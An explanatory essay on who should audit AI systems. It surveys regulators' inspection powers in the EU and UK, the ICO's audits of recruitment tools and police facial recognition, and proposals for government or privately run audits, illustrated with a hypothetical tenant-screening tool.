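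Italy's data-protection authority used these powers on Foodinho, a food-delivery company whose software scored couriers and decided who got first choice of shifts. Inspectors visited the company in 2019 and could see how it had designed the scoring, information the couriers did not have. In 2021 the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to check the system's accuracy and prevent customers' ratings from leading to discrimination.

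Such inspections take time that many authorities don't have. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff at all the national authorities for a 2024 report and found widespread shortages of money and people. Authorities must deal with individual complaints, which leaves less time for investigations they choose themselves. Nobody publishes a common count of the AI systems these authorities have audited.

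### The British powers

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the regulator still better known as the ICO enforces it. In 2026 the ICO became the Information Commission, which is run by a board and took over all the ICO's functions, according to the ICO's *A year in review*.

The regulator's strongest audit tool is the assessment notice, set out in *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146*. Without needing to suspect a breach, the regulator can use a notice to enter business premises, see documents and equipment, demand explanations, and watch an organisation process personal data. Normally the organisation can appeal first and need not comply until the appeal is over. In urgent cases the regulator can demand compliance after seven days, or sooner if it reasonably suspects a violation. Staff interviews under an assessment notice are voluntary.

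The ICO's *One year on* (2026) explains that the regulator can now also compel a witness to attend an interview and require a report from an "approved person". The organisation pays for the report, and the regulator can set its subject, contents and deadline. According to Hersey's *UK data watchdog to use new powers* (2026), an ICO official said this second power would let the regulator demand technical reports on AI models.

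Under the reporting power, the organisation nominates an auditor, but the regulator can reject an unsuitable candidate and approve another. This prevents the most blatant attempts to choose a lenient auditor, although the organisation still makes the first choice. The ICO plans to publish guidance before using the new powers, except in the most serious cases.

### The audits of recruitment tools

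Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited several developers and providers of AI tools for recruitment, which it did not name (ICO, 2024). Every company had agreed to take part, so the ICO did not use its compulsory powers.

The tools covered most of the hiring process. Some searched databases for people who might suit a vacancy, others scored CVs, and others assessed candidates through games, psychometric tests or video interviews. The ICO left out generative AI, such as recruitment chatbots, and tools that process biometric data, such as software for detecting emotions in video.

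The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) lists the auditors' main methods as reviewing each company's policies, interviewing its privacy and technical staff, and reading documents such as design records and system specifications. The auditors examined the same ten areas at each company, including security, the use of data for training, human review, and accuracy and bias. The report lists no test in which they ran applicants of their own through the tools. The audits therefore examined how well the companies checked their systems more than how fairly the systems treated people.

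Many providers tested for accuracy and bias, often with the four-fifths rule that American regulators use. One had launched its tool without a formal accuracy test, reasoning that it was "at least better than random". The auditors were fairly tolerant of this because the tool gave only rough grades and recruiters could correct them. They warned that the same standard would usually be unlawful for a tool that made decisions by itself.

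More seriously, some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and several guessed people's gender or ethnicity, often from their names. Providers generally used these guesses to check for bias, but they could not show that the guesses were accurate enough, and the categories were too broad to reveal how smaller ethnic groups fared. The guessing was often unlawful too, because candidates didn't know about it and the provider had no legal basis for holding such sensitive data. Some of New York's auditors had also guessed race from names.

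The auditors found problems that an outsider sending test résumés would not have found. One company, which the report calls Organisation A, collected profiles from job sites and data vendors and promised to delete them after a year. But the one-year period restarted whenever a profile changed, so the company kept most of its database indefinitely. It also could not show that it had kept training data separate from test data. If the two overlap, a tool may score well on examples it has already seen, and the test can miss errors and bias.

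Responsibility was often unclear too. Data-protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, while a "processor" follows the controller's instructions. Several providers wrongly called themselves processors, and some tried to leave all the legal duties to the employers who bought their tools. The ICO rejected this where a provider used candidates' data to improve a model for all its customers. New York's hiring law, by contrast, puts no duties on providers.

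The auditors made 296 recommendations and wrote 42 advisory notes. Companies fully accepted 97 per cent of the recommendations and partly accepted the rest. They rated the audits at 9 out of 10 or better for improving their understanding and reducing their risks. These ratings suggest that the advice was useful, but companies might have given lower ones to a regulator that had imposed costly changes.

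It is less clear how much the companies changed. In its press release, the ICO said it had followed up and confirmed that they had carried out its recommended actions. In its full report, it said only that it had followed up with certain companies that had significant outstanding risks, and confirmed that they had done work towards the recommendations. One audited company, quoted in the same press release, was still "actively working" on them. It is safer to conclude that some important changes had begun.

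Job applicants cannot find out which tools the ICO examined. When someone asked for the advisory notes, the ICO (2024) released them but removed anything that would identify a company. It argued that naming companies that had volunteered could make others reluctant to cooperate. It also withheld part of its answer to a later request about the audits, as recorded in the ICO's *IC-520660-G9P6* (2026).

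Secrecy meant that an employer could not tell whether its supplier was the one keeping profiles indefinitely, and that competitors could not win business by being better. Publicity may also push companies to improve, as it perhaps did after *Gender Shades*. The worry about cooperation is reasonable, but the ICO did not depend entirely on goodwill, because it could have used an assessment notice on a company that refused to volunteer.

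### Police, employers and the ICO's capacity

The ICO then looked at the employers who use such tools. More than 30 employers spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many were probably letting software make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. It said this work was not an audit or investigation, although Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues call it an audit in *The ICO at a turning point*.

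UK law changed as the work was ending. Since 5 February 2026, it has allowed such automated decisions more freely, provided that people get safeguards and can challenge the result (Kingsley Napley, 2026). An employer's hiring system that broke the old rules could therefore comply with the new ones with no change to its software.

In August 2025, the ICO also announced audits of police use of facial recognition, starting with South Wales Police and Gwent Police (ICO, 2025). By August 2026 it had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Compliance was inconsistent, and forces needed better training, clearer records, and checks on accuracy and bias. The ICO named the police forces, unlike the recruitment companies, and they still accepted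 its advice.

An audit of procedures can miss poor accuracy, as a separate experiment in Essex shows. Essex Police, one of the forces the ICO audited, paid actors to walk past its cameras. At the setting the force used, the system recognised only 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist, though it very rarely identified the wrong person. It was also better at recognising men than women, and Black participants than those from other ethnic groups, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports. Regulators can measure accuracy directly, and in public research described in the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), 53 per cent of people named it as a top factor in regulating the technology, more than named training or protection against bias.

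The ICO has been reluctant to punish organisations. In 2024/25 it issued two fines under the UK GDPR and no enforcement notices, while reprimands fell from 31 to 9. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, calls this a severe weakening and notes that Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines. Bishop and colleagues report that the next year the ICO issued eight fines totalling £32.4 million and two enforcement notices. Most of these actions concerned security or children's data rather than AI, though the ICO was also investigating the chatbot Grok.

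The number of complaints it received also nearly doubled to 76,743 in 2025/26, and the share it handled within six months fell from 98.4 to 69.5 per cent. The commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in June 2026 during an investigation into his workplace conduct. A regulator in this position can still run a few audits a year, but it can't regularly inspect every significant AI system.

### The European Commission and its AI Office

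The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission inspect the largest platforms directly, as well as read yearly reports from the auditors those platforms hire. The Commission can enter their offices, copy records, interview people who agree to it, and require explanations of algorithms. It can also order access to databases and appoint outside experts. These powers now cover ChatGPT too. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the platforms pay a yearly fee towards supervision.

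The European Commission relies partly on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) for technical help. ECAT opened in Seville in April 2023 with plans for about 30 staff. Its scientists analyse platforms' reports, study recommendation systems and design tests. They have no power to investigate by themselves, but the Commission uses their work in its cases, so a platform cannot ignore their requests as easily as a university's.

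The best-known technical use of these powers is the European Commission's investigation of X. In January 2025 the Commission demanded internal documents about X's recommendation system and recent changes to it, ordered X to preserve future records, and asked for access to some of X's technical interfaces. A year later it extended the investigation to X's plan to base recommendations on Grok. The Commission fined X in December 2025, but not on the basis of a finding about the recommendation system, so it is not yet clear what a government can prove by examining a feed.

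The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge whether a company complies with the Act when the company's documents are not enough. It can demand access to the model through a developer interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

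The AI Office's power to evaluate models is potentially the strongest audit power over frontier developers in force anywhere. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic or OpenAI has whatever access the company grants, while the AI Office can insist on access. But its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and no completed evaluation was publicly known by early December. The office had more than 125 employees in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy staff, and had set aside about €9 million for contractors to develop and run tests of dangerous capabilities. That may pay for a few serious evaluations, but METR's short inquiry at OpenAI used model access worth about $400,000.

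### What these powers miss

Each authority can audit only against its own law, so it may have all the powers it needs to inspect a system and still have no rule that the system breaks. Suppose a chatbot gives a woman in North Dakota the wrong rules on abortion, as tests at the University of Pennsylvania found chatbots often do. The CFPB has no role, because the question isn't about money. Data-protection law offers little help, because the error concerns abortion law, not personal data. The FTC would need to show a misleading promise by the company or a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid.

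These laws apply unevenly, even to a single harm. In Europe, a platform that exposes children to harmful material may face a fine if it is big enough for the European Commission to designate as very large, while a national regulator with fewer staff oversees smaller platforms. In the United States, the CFPB has authority over a biased credit model but cannot examine an employer's hiring tool that works in much the same way.

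Confidentiality rules also limit who can help regulators. The FTC can show a company's secret records to consultants it hires, if they agree in writing to keep them confidential, but it can't open the records to academics generally, who might spot mistakes. The CFPB treats its examination reports as confidential and restricts what the companies themselves may reveal. For ICO staff, disclosing what they learn can be a crime if they lack lawful authority to do so. Companies would resist inspection much harder without these protections. But the protections make regulators depend on their own few technical staff and on contractors, and prevent the kind of public checking that exposed the mistakes in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

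The FTC and state attorneys general mostly act after something has gone wrong. Rite Aid's system ran for eight years, and the FTC issued its order eleven years after the system was introduced. A general study can begin earlier, but it does not stop a release. The CFPB, the ICO and the European authorities can inspect a system before anyone complains, although they usually learn about it only once it is in use. A company in Europe must consult its data-protection authority before it starts processing data, but only if its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. Companies can get such assessments wrong, and several of the recruitment firms the ICO audited had not correctly identified their legal duties.

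## Should a government body run the audits itself?

Existing authorities can inspect an AI system only when a law they enforce applies to it, and few have the staff to test one thoroughly. Several proposals would create a public body with wider powers, but they differ on whether its employees should examine AI systems themselves or supervise private auditors.

### The main proposals

Deborah Raji, who had repeated the *Gender Shades* test of facial recognition software, set out an early American plan for AI audits in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). A national system would collect reports of harm from AI to help decide what to audit first. An independent board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work. A regulator would get certified auditors the data they needed from companies.

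Raji thought the FTC could do much of this, because it already had broad access to companies' records, a database of complaints, a way to vet outside auditors and the power to enforce the law. Congress would probably have to loosen the FTC's confidentiality rules first. Raji and colleagues later suggested that the board could follow the example of the PCAOB, which inspects American accounting firms. It could bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and discipline auditors who break its rules.

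Cohen and colleagues at Georgetown University want continuous monitoring, because a single inspection soon goes out of date when a system keeps changing. Under their proposal, regulators would run experiments inside companies' systems and could order a company to run a test it had avoided. Where a mistake could endanger lives, regulators could demand all the data and code needed to reproduce a system's outputs exactly.

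Cohen and colleagues consider it infeasible for the government to carry out every audit itself, even with the three new federal bodies that the Georgetown plan needs. A central board would lend technical experts to other agencies and keep supervisors permanently inside the most important platforms. A research institute would arrange access for academics, journalists and campaigners. An audit board would oversee private auditors, whom agencies would assign at random and pay from company fees.

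In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing body that could audit any company that applied for a licence. Companies would have to register if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the senators' one-page outline.

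Their later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is narrower and tougher. It would set up a testing office in the Department of Energy for models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they refused. A company would have to take part before releasing its model, but could release it even if the test results were bad. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a tracking page, lists no step after the bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025.

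Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of AI models that pose unacceptable risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies. Under his proposal, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The testers could be government employees or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

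Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. Under one of its options, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator or a finding by the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own opinion of the danger. This would protect companies from arbitrary bans, but a lenient evaluator, even a qualified one, could leave the agency with no grounds to intervene. To address this, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It adds that a government team could eventually replace private evaluators altogether.

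OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. Its evaluators could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The main alternative to government testers is a market of private auditors overseen by a public body. Raji's board would work this way, and California's law on verification organisations is a weak version, since it doesn't require companies to hire one. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, called for mandatory independent audits of the riskiest systems. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* reports that the agency's head, Alan Davidson, compared them to the financial audits of public companies.

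### What nine other audit systems suggest

Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in nine existing audit systems, eight American and one European. The systems include the certification of aircraft and medical software, and audits of company accounts, radio devices and online platforms. The researchers rated each system low, medium or high on seven factors, four of which make up what they call "criticality": how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is.

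Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market. Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step rule:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it.
2. Otherwise, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could build them. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
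3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

One paper on advanced AI concludes that public bodies should take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's internals or could reveal how to misuse it. Private firms under public oversight could review a developer's management, carry out most security audits and run standard black-box tests.

Stein and colleagues describe who audits what, and acknowledge that they did not measure whether the audits work. A government may inspect nuclear plants closely because inspection prevents accidents, or because voters fear the plants. The rule also gives no firm answer for AI. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, advanced AI averages between 1.7 and 2.86 across the seven factors. The bottom of that range is close to the score for financial services and the top is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity, so people who disagree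 about how dangerous AI is can apply the rule and reach opposite conclusions.

Their staffing estimates are even rougher. They counted the public employees who work on audits in seven of the industries, then scaled those numbers to the size of the American AI industry, estimated at $25 billion in 2024.

| US audit system | Average score | Public audit staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
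| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

From this they conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors for advanced AI. The method is shaky, as they partly admit. If AI revenue doubled, every estimate in the last column would double, even if the number of developers stayed the same. The figure for accounting also looks much too low if it is meant to include the PCAOB, which employs hundreds of people. Accounting is the usual model for a public overseer of private auditors, so the low figure makes such an overseer seem to need almost no staff.

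A better basis for the estimate is their assumption that gathering the evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Testing one model for Amodei's four dangers could then take up to 48 people, and testing one model from each of five developers at the same time could take up to 240. The EU's AI Office had little more than half that many employees in 2025.

### The case for government auditors

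METR sees what Anthropic and OpenAI agree to show it, whereas a government inspector with the right powers could demand access and arrive unannounced. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods, and AI companies have more precise ways to change what inspectors see. Cohen and colleagues recall that Uber used its data to identify city transport officials and reject their ride requests. A law could ban and punish such deception.

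However, a legislature can also give private auditors a right of access, as Illinois has done. The need to compel access is therefore a reason to pass a law, but only partly a reason to have government employees run the audits.

Government auditors also have no client to please. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this matters, but its auditors were private even under the new system, so it supports having the government appoint private auditors at least as much as having it run the audits itself.

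Government staff have a clearer advantage in handling secrets. To judge whether a chatbot gives real help with a nuclear or biological weapon, a tester may need classified knowledge of which details matter. The Department of Energy, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, already employs people with that knowledge. Private specialists can get security clearances, but a government will reasonably want to limit how many people know such things.

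A government agency could also order a company to fix a dangerous fault and then test the system again, whereas a private auditor can only report the fault. But employees may speak less freely to an auditor who can ban their product, and the agency may be reluctant to admit that it was wrong about a fault it has already punished.

### Six objections

AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than an ordinary civil-service salary. Public testers have also missed important problems. NIST overlooked racial differences in facial recognition for years, and Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration largely relied on companies' own limited data when it assessed medical AI. Public inspectors can also be inconsistent. In one study cited by Raji and colleagues, food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the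 health code.

Some of these problems are fixable. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made food inspections more accurate and consistent. Congress already lets several financial regulators pay more than the normal federal scale. An agency can also hire outside experts for particular tests. Davidson warned in 2024 that building a working AI audit system, including a workforce of auditors, could take years. That delay would affect private audits too, and a government that hired quickly might simply take people from METR and Apollo Research.

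One objection to a government body is that it would be slow. The investor David Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down.

The critics have evidence that regulators can be slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how US officials took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number in an air-quality standard. Amodei himself complains in his essay that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process.

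But running a test is much quicker than writing a national rule, and a law can set a deadline for it. For example, the law could let a company release its model if the agency has not objected within 30 days, and the agency could still reverse the release later. The 30 days should start only once the company has supplied everything the testers need. Otherwise, the company could use up the time by answering slowly.

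**Capture by industry.** Some people suspect that large companies want strict rules because small competitors can't afford them. When Amodei published his plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this concern by exempting almost all start-ups. They cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

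Capture can also happen when a regulator depends on a company's knowledge. The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Conflict-of-interest rules like those in Hawley and Blumenthal's outline would not have solved that problem, because the FAA had handed much of the work to Boeing. An AI agency would need enough staff to repeat a company's most important tests. Private auditors are no safer from capture, since they also depend on the company's knowledge and usually on its money.

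A president could use an audit agency to punish a company that criticised the government or to spare a friendly one. This has become harder to prevent in the United States. Caputo explains that on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. As a result, the "independent oversight body" in the senators' 2023 outline would now have much less independence.

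Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to hold all equally capable models to the same standards, and perhaps ask a court to impose any penalty. These requirements would protect against an unfair ban, but they would do little about an agency that chose not to investigate, because American courts rarely force an agency to do so. The halt to the CFPB's examinations in 2025 shows how easily oversight can stop. A law can reduce the damage by letting state authorities and private auditors keep their own rights of access, so that one dismissal at the agency does not end all audits.

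Government audits could enable surveillance. To audit a chatbot or a feed, officials may need records of what people asked, watched or wrote, which police or immigration officers would also find useful. Cohen and colleagues want strict legal limits on such reuse and point to the Census Act, which bars the use of census answers for anything but statistics. A later government could repeal or ignore the limits. It is safer for auditors to work on small samples at the company's premises and take away only the results.

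A federal auditor might be too lenient with a product that its own government relies on. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo. The best answer is to give the job to an auditor who doesn't report to the government using the product. For example, the New York State Comptroller exposed a city department's weak enforcement of the hiring law, and had no reason to protect that department. Journalists and researchers need legal protection because they are independent too, and no official can tell them to drop a case.

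### One tenant-screening tool, three audits

A hypothetical case shows how the choice of auditor might affect an audit. A company sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent, and each landlord sets a minimum score. Tenants' groups suspect that the tool discriminates against Black applicants, partly because it counts eviction cases that courts dismissed.

Suppose only the company knows the following facts. At the standard cut-off, the tool approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 68 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.85. Many landlords in expensive cities use a stricter cut-off, at which it approves 60 and 42 per cent respectively, a ratio of 0.70. If the tool ignored dismissed cases, the second ratio would rise to 0.90 and the tool would predict unpaid rent just as well. Suppose also that the law forbids a screening method with unequal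 effects if an equally good alternative would reduce them.

*The company commissions the audit.* A large landlord reads a critical news story and asks for reassurance, so the company hires an auditor. The contract covers the current version of the tool at its standard cut-off. The auditor gets the data within days, correctly calculates the ratio as 0.85, and reports that it is above the usual warning line of 0.8. The company puts a summary on its website and changes nothing. The report is accurate, but the contract left out the landlords whose applicants fared worst. Still, if the company sincerely wanted to find the problem, commissioning an audit would probably be the quickest way to do it.

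*A public body appoints the auditor.* Complaints go to a national reporting system. The overseer draws a private auditor at random from an accredited list and pays the fee from an industry levy. The law entitles the auditor to records from the company and its customers, so the auditor can check the cut-offs landlords actually use. The auditor finds the ratio of 0.70, tries the tool without dismissed cases, finds the better version and sends a report to the regulator.

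This audit might never start if it depends on complaints. Rejected applicants often don't know that a score played a part, and Raji and colleagues cite evidence that people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to city hotlines about local problems. The overseer should therefore also pick some companies to audit at random. The audit could also fail after it is finished, if the regulator has other priorities and doesn't act on the report.

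*Government employees run the audit.* The agency selects the company without waiting for a complaint. Inspectors copy the records, send in fictitious applicants and order tests of versions of the tool that the company has never tried. They find the same ratio and solution. They then order the company to stop counting dismissed cases, publish the order and return six months later to check.

A government audit is the best of the three if everything works, but the agency may not have time to do it. If it has 12 auditors and each audit takes four of them three months, it can do 12 audits a year. In a market with 60 screening firms, it could audit each firm only once every five years. In the meantime, a new agency head might drop cases about unequal effects. If public housing authorities use the tool, other parts of government may want a mild report. And if the inspectors copy applicants' immigration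 details, some people may stop applying for flats.

Stein and colleagues exclude audits of products like this one, but their reasoning is still useful. The tests are fairly standard, the information is confidential but not a state secret, and there are many companies to check. Appointed private auditors are therefore a sensible choice for the routine work, provided the agency keeps enough staff to repeat some audits and take over the difficult ones. A government body is the more sensible choice for testing whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon, because there are few companies to check and the results are dangerous to share.

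### What a statute would need

A law must first define which systems it covers. The Senate bill sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic proposes a tenth of that, but warns that dangerous models may need less computing power in future. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. No computing threshold would cover the tenant-screening tool, which might run on a laptop. For such systems, the law should list the decisions it covers, such as housing, credit and hiring, and apply to both the companies that sell the tools and those that use them.

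Auditors need the power to enter without notice, test both the public product and the model inside it, and make a company produce evidence that does not yet exist. Cohen and colleagues would enforce these powers with fines that rise with company size, some of them automatic, and with personal fines for executives who control at least half the shareholder votes. They published this plan in January 2024. Later that year, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court moved certain civil penalties from agencies' own hearings to courts with juries, so automatic fines would probably face a legal challenge now.

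The Senate bill has no clause on funding, publication or appeals. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. If the law fixed the fees for several years, neither an angry company nor a hostile legislature could quickly cut the auditors' funding.

Raji and colleagues propose a register with at least a summary of every audit, which the law could open to everyone or only to vetted people. They also describe a compromise between publication and confidentiality used in accounting, where the PCAOB does not publish certain defects that a firm fixes within 12 months. This encourages quick repairs, but applicants whom the screening tool had wrongly rejected would never find out about the defect. It would be fairer to delay publication until a dangerous flaw was fixed, but always publish the finding afterwards.

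Companies need a fast way to appeal. Anthropic suggests that the agency could impose an emergency restriction immediately, but that the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. People harmed by AI should also be able to appeal, for example by asking a court or an independent reviewer to examine a refusal to audit.

Someone also has to audit the government's auditors. A second team could repeat a random share of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A body that answers to the legislature could report each year on how long companies wait, which ones nobody has audited, and how often the second team reached a different result.

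### The case for putting other policies first

Some critics think this debate gives audits too much importance. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2023 that audits "should not be the primary policy response to harmful AI". Conner, Shahi and colleagues (2023), of the Center for American Progress, quote this in their advice to the US government. AI Now argues that audits don't change the imbalance of power between large technology companies and the public, may even entrench it, and put most of the work of holding companies to account on the people with the fewest resources.

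The last reason applies mainly to outside audits, in which volunteers and small non-profits test the products of very rich companies. A well-funded public auditor would take over much of that work. The point about power is harder to answer, because auditors usually assume that a system will exist and check whether it meets a standard. They rarely consider whether a landlord should be allowed to rank people with a secret score at all, or whether a few companies should control so much of the technology.

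Conner and colleagues expect audits to be important but not sufficient. They also want a federal privacy law, new competition laws, government review of some high-risk systems before release, and bans on certain dangerous uses. In the tenant-screening example, a legislature could forbid landlords and their suppliers from using dismissed eviction cases. This would protect applicants at all 60 screening firms without a dispute over impact ratios or a five-year wait.

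Someone would still have to check that the firms obeyed, since applicants can't see what goes into a score. But checking whether a tool uses a forbidden piece of data is far easier than judging whether it is fair. New York's hiring law took the opposite approach, requiring employers to publish their ratios but setting no limit on them.
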